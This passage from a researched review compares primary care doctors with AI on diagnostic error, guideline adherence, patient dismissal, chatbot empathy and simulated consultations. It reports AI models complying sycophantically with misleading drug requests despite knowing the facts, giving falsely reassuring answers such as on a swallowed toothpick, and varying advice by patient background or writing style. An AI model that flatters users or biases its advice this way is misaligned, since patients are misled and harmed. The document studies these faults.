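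The English reviewers found that problems in the consultation itself, such as the questions asked, the examination or the choice of tests, contributed to 68% of the missed diagnoses. Problems with following up and keeping track of information contributed to 48%, and nearly three-quarters of the cases had more than one cause. An AI that asks thorough questions could prevent some of these errors, but not those caused by a skipped physical examination. It could catch a forgotten test result only if the clinic had connected the AI to the laboratory's records.

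*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a misdiagnosis. The figure comes from a model, not an audit. For 15 dangerous diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases in a year by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies. For stroke, they estimated 952,000 cases, of which doctors initially missed 17.5%, or 166,000, leading to 94,000 deaths and permanent disabilities. They then scaled up the total for the 15 diseases to cover all the others.

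The researchers put the plausible range at 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting cases gave 549,000. The total includes 371,000 deaths, about four times the number implied by the figures Blease cites. They are uncertain how many of the harms doctors could have prevented.

The 795,000 figure also covers hospitals and emergency departments, where most of the error rates for strokes and infections come from. In primary care, missed cancers probably matter more, and the error rate for cancer depends on how long a diagnosis must be delayed to count as an error. The estimate for colorectal cancer is 9.6%, but the plausible range is wide (8.4% to 47.7%), largely because studies used different cutoffs for delay.

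Newer audits have not produced a better figure for primary care. *The Safety of Outpatient Health Care* (Levine, Syrowatka and Salmasian, 2024) reviewed the 2018 records of 3,103 patients at 11 outpatient sites in Massachusetts. Nurses used triggers to look for possible harm, and physicians made the final judgment. Seven percent of patients had suffered at least one adverse event, meaning harm from their care, but the most common kind was a drug side effect, not a missed diagnosis. A more recent hospital study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, cites earlier research that found diagnostic errors in 5% to 13% of outpatients and 5% to 23% of inpatients.

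Emanuel's admission that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose fairly summarizes the research. He told Southwick that one reason to do more studies is that the data are needed "for comparison" with AI. The audits also support his statement that the number isn't zero. Even the strictest reading of the English data, 1.6% of consultations, would come to more than five million of the 340 million consultations in English general practice each year.

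### What "5%" means

The two large audits use different denominators, although they are often quoted together as showing an error rate of about 5%. The table shows how the error rate changes with the denominator.

| Audit | Rate is a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | primary care visits | 5,126 ÷ 212,165 | 2.4% |
| Singh and colleagues | patients seen in a year | 5,126 ÷ 81,483 | 6.3% |
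| Singh and colleagues | all US adults in a year | 6.29% × 80.5% who see a doctor | 5.1% |
| Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | all consultations | 89 ÷ 2,057 | 4.3% |
| Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | consultations with new diagnostic activity | 89 ÷ 1,199 | 7.4% |

The American rate is higher per patient than per visit because the average patient made 2.6 visits. The per-patient rate also assumes that no patient had two errors. The rate for the whole adult population is lower than the per-patient rate because about a fifth of adults don't see a doctor in a given year. The English 4.3% should therefore be compared with the American rate of 2.4% per visit, and the difference may reflect how strict the reviewers were as much as how good the doctors were.

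The figure also depends on the period it covers. If every adult had an independent 5.08% chance of a diagnostic error each year, 41% would have at least one within ten years. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis at less than 0.1% per visit. All of these figures are compatible, but citing only one can make doctors look either dangerous or safe.

None of these audit figures can be compared with an AI's score on test cases. Every written case has a diagnosis to find, and test writers tend to choose hard cases, whereas 42% of consultations in the English audit involved no new diagnostic activity. An AI that gets 10% of written cases wrong is therefore not necessarily worse than the doctors, even though its error rate is about four times their 2.4%. The audits also used a more lenient standard. Singh and colleagues did not count unusual presentations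 or sensible decisions to wait and see as errors, whereas any test answer that differs from the key counts as wrong.

In other ways the comparison favors the AI, because a written case already includes the facts a doctor would have to gather. The English GPs made many of their errors while gathering facts, for instance when choosing tests.

The rates in Newman-Toker's model look more like test scores, because every patient in the denominator had the disease. According to the model, doctors miss about 11% of dangerous diseases. But this figure doesn't include false alarms. An AI that suspected a stroke in every dizzy patient would miss very few strokes among them, and would also send many people for needless scans. Newman-Toker and colleagues warn that reducing missed diagnoses by raising more false alarms doesn't count as better diagnosis. A fair comparison would need to use the same cases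 for the AI and the doctors, and have reviewers apply one definition of error to both without knowing which was which.

### How much recommended care patients get

Guideline adherence is easier to audit, because the reviewer checks the record against a list instead of judging what the doctor should have suspected. Blease's claim that patients get evidence-based treatment only about half the time matches the best-known American result. In *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003) telephoned adults in 12 metropolitan areas and got permission to copy their medical records from the previous two years. They checked the records against 439 indicators covering 30 conditions and preventive care. An indicator might be whether a person with diabetes had a regular blood sugar test. The score was the number of times patients received the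 recommended care divided by the number of times they were eligible for it.

Patients received 54.9% of recommended care overall. The figure was 64.7% for high blood pressure, 45.4% for diabetes and 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Patients missed needed care much more often than they received unnecessary care. Advice and counseling had the lowest rate of any type of care, at 18%. Poor record-keeping may explain part of this, since a doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking without writing it down.

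Later studies used different lists, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 54.9%. *The Quality of Outpatient Care Delivered to Adults in the United States, 2002 to 2013* (Levine, Linder and Landon, 2016) used a large government survey that asks people about their care. Overall, care improved little over those years, despite a decade of attention to quality. The share of patients who got the recommended medical treatment rose from 36% to 42%, and the share who got recommended counseling rose from 43% to 50%. Diabetes care did not improve, and the rate at which doctors avoided unnecessary antibiotics fell from 50% to 44%.

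*Few Americans Receive All High-Priority, Appropriate Clinical Preventive Services* (Borsky, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) reported that only 8% of adults aged 35 and over had received every high-priority preventive service recommended for them. This is an all-or-nothing measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 54.9% figure. A person who needs ten services and has an 80% chance of getting each has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten.

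### A working day of 27 hours

One reason for these gaps is that the recommendations don't fit into a doctor's day. Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, simulated a doctor with 2,500 patients who were typical of American adults, and added up the time it would take to give all of them the care that national guidelines recommend. It came to 26.7 hours per working day:

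- 14.1 hours for preventive care
- 7.2 hours for chronic disease
- 2.2 hours for new complaints
- 3.2 hours for records and messages

This is one of the better arguments for AI in primary care. Better training might help if doctors left out care because they didn't know about it, but it can't give them more time. Software can talk to thousands of patients at once. Each patient would spend only about two and a half hours a year, since the 26.7 hours a day, over about 240 working days, would be divided among 2,500 patients.

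However, the estimate supports delegation in general. Porter and colleagues also simulated a practice in which nurses, counselors and other staff took over the tasks they could do, and the doctor's share fell to 9.3 hours. Whether AI or more staff should fill the gap depends on cost and on who can be hired. The simulation also includes everything the guidelines recommend, whether or not each item is worth the time. A doctor who can do only a third of it has to choose, so some of the omissions found in an audit will be sensible choices.

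### When departing from a guideline is right

Most guidelines deal with one disease, but many older patients have several. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with five common conditions: chronic lung disease, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. They worked out what her doctor would prescribe by following the guideline for each one.

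She would take 12 medications in 19 doses at five times of day, costing $406 a month. She would also have a complicated program of diet, exercise, monitoring and appointments. Some treatments for conditions like hers can make another condition worse. Anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure, and steroid tablets for a flare-up of lung disease raise blood sugar and weaken bone. Most of the guidelines Boyd and colleagues reviewed gave doctors little help with such patients. The researchers warned that paying doctors for following guidelines could reward the wrong care.

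An auditor using a list of indicators would give full marks to a doctor who prescribed all 12 drugs. The auditor could mark down a doctor who asked the woman what bothered her most and stopped four of the drugs, though that doctor might well have treated her better. This woman is hypothetical, but McCormick's 79-year-old patient with dementia is harder to treat than she is.

Guideline writers have partly responded to this objection. A 2016 guideline from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises doctors treating patients with several conditions to consider the total burden of treatment and to think about stopping medicines that offer little benefit. The American Diabetes Association accepts looser blood sugar targets for older people in poor health. An AI could follow this advice too, so conflict between guidelines is a stronger objection to judging care by adherence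 scores than to using AI.

Patients also refuse care. Someone who understands what a colonoscopy is for and still doesn't want one has not received bad care, but an audit that counts only completed tests records a gap. The government survey behind the 2016 study has the same problem with drugs. It counts the medicines people obtained, so a prescription that the patient declined or couldn't afford looks the same as one the doctor never wrote. An AI with more time to explain might persuade some patients, and it could suggest a cheaper drug, but it can't lower the price of a drug when no alternative works.

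Persell, Dolan and colleagues (2010), in *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures*, studied a Chicago practice where doctors could record a medical reason for not following a recommendation. Other doctors reviewed the reasons and judged more than nine in ten to be appropriate. The study covered only departures that doctors had chosen to explain, so it would not include omissions caused by forgetting or running out of time.

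Advice can also match a guideline without being good advice. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed an LLM's recommendations for 20 hospital patients who might need help with breathing. They judged 95% of the recommendations consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In six cases, the LLM had left out clinically important information. The sample is tiny and intensive care differs greatly from primary care, but an AI in primary care could also score high on guideline adherence while giving advice that doctors disagree with.

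Good judgment probably doesn't explain most of the 45% of recommended care that patients in McGlynn's audit didn't receive. Conflicting guidelines can't explain why patients received only a tenth of the recommended care for alcohol dependence, or why doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics in 2013 than in 2002. Many of the adults in these studies had one chronic disease or none, and for them a skipped blood pressure check is usually an oversight. An AI that reliably follows guidelines would help these patients most. For people like Boyd's 79-year-old, who need primary care the most, the audits can't show whether a doctor was careless or careful.

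## Patient reports and recordings: who is dismissed, and whether AI listens better

Audits of medical records rarely catch dismissal, which is when a clinician discounts or fails to pursue a patient's concern, so evidence of how often it happens has to come from patients and from recordings of visits. Dismissal matters separately from medical knowledge, because doctors can't apply what they know to a symptom they ignore.

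### Dismissal and reassurance

Much of good primary care is telling patients they are probably fine, and some will dislike hearing it. *Medical Gaslighting in Gastroenterology*, a review, offers a usable way to tell reassurance from dismissal. Uncertainty about a diagnosis is appropriate if the doctor acknowledges the symptoms, explains the reasoning and makes a clear plan to look again.

Suppose two doctors each see a 30-year-old woman with headaches, and neither orders a scan. The first examines her, explains why a tumor is unlikely, and asks her to return in three weeks, or at once if her vision changes. The second tells her it's stress. Only the second doctor dismissed her. The first may still be wrong, but that would be an error rather than a dismissal.

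Doctors can also raise a psychological cause without dismissing anyone. *Lived experiences and perspectives of persons with conditions marked by autonomic dysfunction* reports interviews with patients whose illnesses disturb functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. These patients did not mind clinicians recognizing anxiety or depression, but they objected when clinicians blamed complicated physical symptoms entirely on anxiety or depression without investigating properly.

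Many researchers don't clearly define dismissal, so figures from different studies often measure different things. *What do we know about medical invalidation and related concepts?* (Lerch and Stille, 2026) reviewed 158 publications on patients who felt disbelieved or ignored. Only 40 clearly defined what they were studying, and 58 gave no definition. The popular term "medical gaslighting" implies that the doctor means to make patients doubt themselves, but the publications did not assess anyone's intentions.

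### What patients report

The best figures come from KFF, a nonprofit that researches US health policy, because it recruits people at random instead of inviting volunteers with a story to tell. KFF's *Women's Experiences with Provider Communication and Interactions in Health Care Settings* (2023) reports a survey of 5,145 women and about 1,200 men aged 18 to 64, conducted in the spring of 2022. Among those who had seen a provider in the previous two years, 29% of women and 21% of men said a doctor had dismissed their concerns. Fifteen percent of women and 12% of men said a provider had not believed they were telling the truth.

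Those are shares of people over two years, not shares of visits. Patients in the American audit of diagnostic errors averaged 2.6 primary care visits a year. At that pace, a 29% chance over two years is equivalent to about 6% per visit, if every visit carries the same risk. The real rate could be lower, because the question also covered specialists, or higher, if the same patients are dismissed repeatedly.

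Thirty-six percent of women with a disability or ongoing health condition reported dismissal, compared with 22% of other women. These are also the patients who need primary care most. KFF asked about four bad experiences (dismissal, disbelief, unfounded assumptions and blame). Overall, 38% of women reported at least one, compared with 46% of women aged 18 to 35 and 46% of uninsured women.

Black women were only slightly more likely than white women to say a provider had disbelieved them (18% versus 15%), but the gap was much wider when the question mentioned race. In KFF's 2024 survey, 19% of Black women said that someone in a health care setting had treated them unfairly or disrespectfully because of their race, compared with 2% of white women.

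That later survey, reported in KFF's *A Closer Look at Negative Interactions Experienced by Women in Health Settings*, asked people whether a provider had done any of five things during their visits in the past two years. One in five women said a provider had ignored a direct request or question. Among all women, 34% reported at least one of the five experiences, compared with 51% of LGBT+ women and 47% of women who identify as disabled.

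The drop from 29% in 2022 to 20% in 2024 is not evidence of progress, because the survey wording changed. "Ignored a direct request", the 2024 wording, is narrower than "dismissed your concerns", since a patient can feel dismissed without having requested anything. The earlier trend is hard to interpret too. KFF's *Women's Health Care Utilization and Costs* put dismissal at 21% of women and 12% of men in 2020, so both figures rose by eight or nine points in two years. Doctors' behavior probably did not worsen that fast. The pandemic disrupted care, and much greater press coverage of medical gaslighting may have led people to describe old experiences in a new way.

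Surveys like these measure how many people felt dismissed and which groups felt it most, but not whether the doctor was wrong. In the 2024 survey, one in ten women reported that a provider had refused to prescribe pain medication they thought they needed, and some of those refusals will have been medically sound. Surveys also miss some errors, because a patient who accepts false reassurance and never learns of the missed disease has nothing to report.

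Surveys of people with one disease usually find more dismissal, partly because of whom they sample. *Experiences of Care and Gaslighting in Patients With Vulvovaginal Disorders* surveyed patients at a referral clinic and found that those who had seen more clinicians reported more gaslighting. The paper notes that bad experiences and hard-to-diagnose conditions both lead people to seek another doctor. People whose first doctor listened and solved the problem never reach such a clinic. KFF's random samples avoid this problem, but the results aren't broken down by diagnosis, so they can't show how often doctors attribute physical symptoms to a patient's psychiatric illness, which *Medical gaslighting* describes as a common route to dismissal.

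### What recordings show

Recordings don't depend on the patient's memory or mood. The widely repeated claim that doctors interrupt after 11 seconds comes from an analysis of 112 recorded American consultations, which CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported on. In 49% of primary care visits and 20% of specialist visits, the doctor asked why the patient had come. Across both groups, doctors who asked interrupted two-thirds of the patients, after a median of 11 seconds.

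Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, objected that uninterrupted patients spoke for a median of only six seconds. They argued that at least half of the interrupted patients should therefore have finished within 11 seconds. This doesn't quite follow, because the uninterrupted patients probably had the least to say, and many of their statements just meant that they had no concerns.

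A better objection is that an interruption need not be a dismissal. The researchers counted any remark that stopped the patient's account, and 59% of the interruptions were closed questions, such as where a pain is. Even "tell me more about this pain" could count as an interruption. The recordings also came from trials of decision aids for treatments such as statins or diabetes drugs, so the doctor and patient may already have known what the visit was about.

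Failing to ask at all is more worrying than interrupting after 11 seconds. A doctor who never asks why the patient came hasn't rejected any concern, so the patient may go home content. CMAJ also cites British research suggesting that patient satisfaction surveys might not reveal poor listening. An AI that opens every consultation with "What brings you in today?" and waits for the full answer would fix this fault and add little time, since earlier research found that patients left to talk freely take about a minute and a half on average.

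### The long wait for an endometriosis diagnosis

In endometriosis, tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often causing severe period pain. Doctors may call this main symptom normal because milder period pain is common, which makes the disease a good test of what dismissal does. Diagnosis is usually said to take up to ten years.

In *Time to Diagnose Endometriosis*, De Corte, Klinghardt and colleagues (2024) collected 17 studies published since 2018 and found that the reported time to diagnosis depends on whether it is counted from the first symptom or the first doctor's visit. Surveys that counted from the first symptom gave average waits of 5.4 to 11.4 years, which include the one to four years women typically waited before seeing a doctor. Surveys that counted from the first visit gave 2.3 to 8.6 years, while studies of medical records gave averages of 2.1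 to 3.7 years.

Both surveys and medical records can misstate delays. Women with the worst experiences may be the most likely to answer an online survey, and respondents have to remember dates from long ago. Records miss complaints that the doctor didn't write down. The largest study of records, with 11,793 American women, also sorted delays into three groups that ended at five years, so longer waits could not raise its average.

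The evidence on dismissal comes from one of the smaller studies in the review, a postal survey of 101 British women. Those who felt their GP had not taken their pain seriously waited a median of 12 years from first symptom to diagnosis, compared with six years for the others. This difference alone does not show that dismissal caused the longer wait.

The delay may also partly cause the reports of dismissal, because a woman who waits 12 years has more appointments at which a doctor could dismiss her. Age may be another explanation. In the same survey, women who had cramps as teenagers waited a median of 11 years, compared with two years for those who didn't. Doctors and parents may be quicker to tell a teenager that period pain is normal, and teenagers have more years ahead of them in which to wait. De Corte and colleagues caution that a finding from a single study can't support firm conclusions.

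Dismissal can still cause delay in a way that no record would show. *The help-seeking experiences of adolescents and youth with endometriosis* reviews interviews with young patients, several of whom came to think they were weak or making up their symptoms. One 18-year-old said, "I even started to disbelieve myself." Some then put off seeking help again.

Most of this research describes white women. Endometriosis UK, a patients' charity, says that 93% of respondents to its 2026 report on endometriosis care were white. It therefore worked with another charity, Cysters, to survey more than 500 patients from ethnically diverse communities, and found that they had waited a year and eight months longer than the UK average. Both samples probably overrepresent people in touch with a charity.

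### Who writes the kinder answer

The claim that AI would treat people better began with an experiment on written answers. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, took 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. They put the questions to the original ChatGPT and removed signs of who had written each answer. Three health professionals then judged each pair, preferring the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

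The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. The doctors were volunteers typing quick replies to strangers, so the study didn't compare the chatbot with doctors seeing patients in person. Five of the study's own authors judged the answers, though they didn't know which were the chatbot's.

Some of the judgments look odd. For a question about a blow to the head, the judges rated the doctor's list of warning signs higher for quality, yet all three preferred the chatbot's answer. Another person had swallowed a toothpick. The chatbot wrote that without symptoms it was "safe to assume that the toothpick has passed", and again all three preferred its answer. The tone was kind, but the reassurance was false, because toothpicks occasionally pierce the bowel days later and an early lack of symptoms doesn't show that one has passed.

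Later experiments mostly had the same result as the first. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 such comparisons. Thirteen favored AI, and the other two, both in dermatology, favored the human doctors. AI's pooled advantage equaled about two points on a ten-point scale. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and got a slightly larger effect, but the two reviews share some studies, including the one by Ayers and colleagues, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

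The person who had asked for help did not rate the answer in any of Howcroft's 15 studies. Health professionals did some or all of the rating in 11, and people standing in for patients took part in four. Most studies measured empathy with a single question written for the study. Only one used a validated questionnaire. In that study, people standing in for patients rated answers by ChatGPT and by neurologists, and the ratings differed by 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, a small difference compared with the headline results.

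Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, separated the effect of an answer's text from the effect of being told who wrote it. They took 65 of the Reddit questions and had 1,454 American adults each read one, with either the doctor's or the chatbot's answer, while imagining that they were the patient. The researchers randomly varied whom they named as the answer's author. The table shows the average empathy ratings, out of 5.

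| Actual author | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Readers rated the chatbot's answers about a point higher than doctors' answers, and rated answers about 0.3 points higher when they thought a doctor had written them. The chatbot's answers therefore scored highest when readers thought they came from a doctor, but readers still preferred them to doctors' answers when they knew a chatbot had written them. This weakens the objection that people can't feel heard by a machine.

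Ruben and colleagues also asked trained students, who didn't know that AI was involved, to mark what each answer contained. The chatbot's answers had more validation and reassurance, but the largest difference was that the doctors' answers seemed rushed. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also found that longer answers got higher ratings for compassion. In one of the experiments that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, full-length ChatGPT answers scored significantly better than those of plastic surgeons and their staff, but brief ones did not. Much of the chatbots' advantage may therefore come from doctors' lack of time, but it is still a real advantage for patients.

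Doctors can also use AI to write more empathetic explanations. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports an experiment on texts for families of intensive care patients. Health professionals gave a high empathy score to 43% of the texts written by doctors alone, 42% of those written by AI alone, and 85% of the AI drafts that a doctor had revised. This favors hybrid care, at least for written explanations.

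These experiments measure tone, but dismissal is mostly about how the patient's concern is handled. Ruben and colleagues print one exchange in full. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta had read that untreated patients die at 35 on average, and asked whether the outlook was good. The doctor replied that the statistic covers people who never get treatment, named the tests that would settle the question, and thought the chances were good. The chatbot sympathized, said the outlook depended on many factors, and suggested that speaking to a mental health professional might help. Many patients in the endometriosis interviews had received similar suggestions.

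*Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) raises a more serious concern: in one study that Richter and colleagues reviewed, patients gave high ratings to AI answers that experts had flagged as potentially harmful, and couldn't tell them apart from the others. Mishuris and colleagues also note that a single written answer can't test whether AI corrects misunderstandings and responds as the patient's story changes, as a conversation requires. But actors in simulated consultations have rated the manner of Google's AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, above that of doctors, so AI's advantage is probably not limited to single answers.

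### Advice that changes with the patient

An AI could respond kindly to every patient and still give some of them worse advice. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether advice varied with a patient's background. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, in 32 versions each. The medical facts stayed the same, but one version left out the patient's background and the others added a label such as Black, homeless, gay or high-income.

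The models gave different advice depending on how the patient was labeled. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, while those with low or middle incomes often got basic tests or none. For some LGBT+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians judged warranted. LGBT+ women already report some of the highest rates of bad experiences with human providers, and sending people with physical complaints for psychiatric assessment is a familiar form of dismissal.

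Some of the differences meant more care. The models more often directed Black and homeless patients to urgent care or invasive procedures, which is overtreatment if the facts of the case don't call for it. The experiment didn't give doctors the same labeled cases, so it doesn't show whether AI is more biased than doctors.

Patients' writing style can affect a chatbot's advice, even if they don't mention details such as their income. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that had no medical meaning. They added typing errors and extra spaces, made the wording hesitant or dramatic, or changed or removed the patient's gender. Across four LLMs, these changes made advice to manage the problem at home roughly 7% to 9% more common. The models also wrongly gave this advice more often to women, even when the researchers had removed explicit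 references to gender.

Patients have similar complaints about doctors. A frightened person who writes dramatically, or someone typing in a second language, may be told to stay at home when a calm, fluent writer with the same symptoms would get an appointment. Newer models have replaced the ones in both experiments, so the exact figures are out of date. A company offering AI care could repeat both tests on its current model and publish the results by patient group.

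### Agreeing with a patient who is wrong

The opposite fault is sycophancy, the tendency of an LLM to go along with a user's claim or request even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested for it using pairs of names for the same drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. A typical request told the model that Tylenol had new side effects and asked it to write a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. The models could match the two names, so they had the knowledge to see that the request made no sense.

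OpenAI's GPT models complied every time, and the most resistant model, a version of Meta's Llama, complied in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts, the better ones rejected 94% of the requests. The models are now old, and their response to a request for a misleading note is only indirect evidence of how a model would respond to a patient who insists on a diagnosis. But the result shows that a model can have the right information and not use it when a user assumes otherwise.

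In primary care, an AI that agrees too readily to patients' requests would probably order needless tests. Suppose 1,000 worried people ask for a test for a disease that one of them has, and the test wrongly comes back positive in 5% of healthy people. If the AI tests them all, about 50 healthy people will get an alarming result for the one true case, and some will go on to scans or biopsies that carry risks. A good doctor would refuse many of these requests and explain why, and a few of those patients would then report in a survey that a provider had ignored them.

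Doctors also give in to patients, which is plausibly one reason they prescribe some unnecessary antibiotics. But a company that used patient ratings to choose between versions of its AI would be selecting for agreement with patients, and the patients who rated potentially harmful answers highly would not have alerted it to the harm.

A sycophantic AI can also dismiss patients. Many patients play down their symptoms, particularly if others have told them for years that their pain is normal. A young woman with undiagnosed endometriosis might type that her periods have always been bad and it's probably nothing. An AI inclined to agree with her would say she is probably right, and she would feel heard even though it had dismissed her symptoms.

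### Whether being heard improves diagnosis

There are good reasons to expect that it does. Lerch and Stille report that patients who feel believed are more likely to disclose symptoms and follow treatment, while those who don't may exaggerate their symptoms or stop seeking help. The English audit traced many missed diagnoses partly to the questions doctors asked. In an older study of recorded visits, doctors who did not ask about the patient's concerns understood the main reasons for the visit less well.

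This evidence is indirect. Richter and colleagues found no randomized trial of whether LLMs improve communication between doctors and patients, and the empathy experiments measured only ratings, not whether anyone got the right diagnosis sooner. Patients who feel heard may also have doctors who are better in other ways. Listening longer brings in more information, but some of it will be irrelevant, and the clinician or AI still has to recognize which symptom matters.

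In the British endometriosis survey, the median time to diagnosis was less than a year once women reached a gynecologist, so most of their wait came before that. This suggests that listening could help most before referral. An AI that took a woman's pain seriously could urge her to get a referral years earlier, but this would shorten her wait only if the AI persisted after she said the pain was normal and someone then agreed to refer her.

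## Simulated consultations and written cases: AI and doctors given the same patients

Audits and surveys can only show where doctors fall short, whereas simulated consultations and written cases can test whether an AI would do better with the same patients. AI has outperformed doctors in most recent comparisons of this kind, which provide most of the evidence that it matches or beats them at the cognitive tasks of medicine. But small choices in the setup can favor either the AI or the doctors.

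### AMIE and the patient actors

Google built AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, to question patients and diagnose them. It trained the system partly on transcripts of real visits and partly on simulated ones, in which the model played doctor, patient and critic. The critic had the correct diagnosis and gave feedback before the "doctor" tried again with the same patient.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE against 20 primary care doctors in Canada and India. It used the format of a medical school examination in which an actor plays a patient from a script. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor had two typed conversations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the doctor then each submitted a plan and a ranked list of three to ten possible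 diagnoses. Three specialists in the relevant field graded both submissions without knowing who had written them.

AMIE named the correct diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors, whether the specialists counted only the first choice or the whole list. The first choice is the fairer comparison because AMIE always listed ten possibilities and the doctors averaged about five, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in how often AMIE and the doctors invented facts, or in how well they judged whether the patient needed an in-person or video visit.

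Tu and colleagues then had AMIE diagnose the patients from the doctors' conversations instead of its own, and it did about equally well. The doctors had therefore asked good enough questions, but AMIE was better at working out what the answers meant. This result counts against Schwamm's claim that a chatbot can't extract information from a patient, at least when the patient is an actor. It also supports hybrid care, since a doctor could hold the conversation and AMIE could suggest diagnoses from it.

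The scenarios left out children and psychiatric problems, and only ten of the 159 were designed around patients with no worrying new diagnosis, who are far more common in real primary care. AMIE seemed to keep its lead in those ten scenarios, but ten are too few to be sure. It matched or beat the doctors in every specialty except the combined group of obstetrics, gynecology and urology. In separate trials with computer-simulated patients, it was less accurate when the patient had poor English.

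### Three visits and 627 guidelines

Much of primary care comes after the diagnosis, when a treatment works badly or a test result changes the doctor's view of the case. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) compared a newer version of AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on this work. Each of the 100 patients, again played by actors, came back twice with new symptoms, test results or reactions to treatment. Clinicians based each scenario on two British guidelines, one from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and one from the reference work BMJ Best Practice.

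AMIE could search 627 guidelines, which together are about five times longer than the underlying model can read at once. The system therefore works in steps:

1. It writes up to five search queries about the patient and compares them with the title and a short summary of each guideline.
2. It selects the closest matches, about six on average, and reads them in full.
3. It drafts four management plans and merges them into one, attaching a citation to each recommendation.

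A faster part of the system talks to the patient in the meantime. The doctors could search the same 627 guidelines and had unlimited time to do so after each consultation. Panels of three specialists then judged each plan without knowing which plans were AMIE's. The table gives the share of plans that met each standard at the third visit.

| Specialists' judgment at the third visit | AMIE | Doctors |
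|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 98% | 81% |
| Free of significant errors | 98% | 89% |
| Chose applicable guidelines | 91% | 92% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 97% | 79% |
| Tests in line with guidelines | 93% | 82% |
| Treatments precise enough | 95% | 67% |
| Avoided inappropriate tests | 88% | 90% |

The doctors found the right guideline as often as AMIE did, but their treatments matched it less often. One likely reason is that the guidelines are typically 30 to 50 pages long, and AMIE can read six of them in under a minute. Another is that some of the doctors' plans were vague. A plan that says "prescribe an antibiotic" doesn't show whether the doctor would have chosen the drug and dose in the guideline. Prescribing software in a clinic makes the doctor specify both, so some of this gap would probably disappear there.

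The doctors' unfamiliarity with British guidelines may explain more of it, since they practiced in Canada and India. A Canadian doctor who prescribes by Canadian guidelines could lose marks without treating the patient badly. But this is less likely to explain why the specialists who graded the plans, who also came from India and North America, judged the doctors' overall plans inappropriate in about a fifth of third visits.

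The study is the best test so far of whether an AI can follow guidelines over several visits. It's weaker evidence on when to depart from them, because each scenario had a reference plan that matched its guidelines, even though many included patients with several diseases whose treatments conflicted. The actors and specialists typically rated AMIE and the doctors equal about half the time on broader qualities of management, such as taking account of the patient's preferences, and otherwise usually preferred AMIE. The visits were only a day or two apart, although the scripts described gaps of weeks or months, so the doctors had less to remember than they would in practice. Liévin and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, say the system is not ready for clinical care.

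### Doctors working from memory

AI's lead can look larger when doctors aren't allowed to look anything up. Ucdal, Yurtsever and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Models and Human Experts in Managing Dyslipidemia*, wrote 30 cases about patients with unhealthy levels of cholesterol or other blood fats. The cases contained 140 questions with answers set in advance from European guidelines. Three LLMs answered 91% correctly. Three Turkish professors of medicine averaged 72%, a specialist scored 50%, and two trainees scored 32% and 21%.

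The doctors had neither the guidelines nor the calculators they normally use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. The LLMs weren't given the guidelines either, but had probably seen them in training, which made the exercise close to an open-book test for them. Ucdal and colleagues accept that this put the doctors at an artificial disadvantage.

The scoring also widened the gap by counting blank answers as wrong. The professors left 69 of their 420 answers blank. They got 86% of the questions they answered right, compared with 94% for the LLMs, which narrows the gap from 19 points to about 8. A professor who leaves a question blank on a test might well look up the answer for a real patient.

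Most of the professors' actual errors concerned target levels for LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries. They often used an old target of under 100 mg/dL, where the guideline now recommends under 55 for patients at very high risk. Ucdal and colleagues suggest that some of these errors may have been sensible allowances for frail patients. This is possible, but one would also expect someone relying on memory to use an old number. More than half of the LLMs' errors were miscalculations of risk, often in elderly women.

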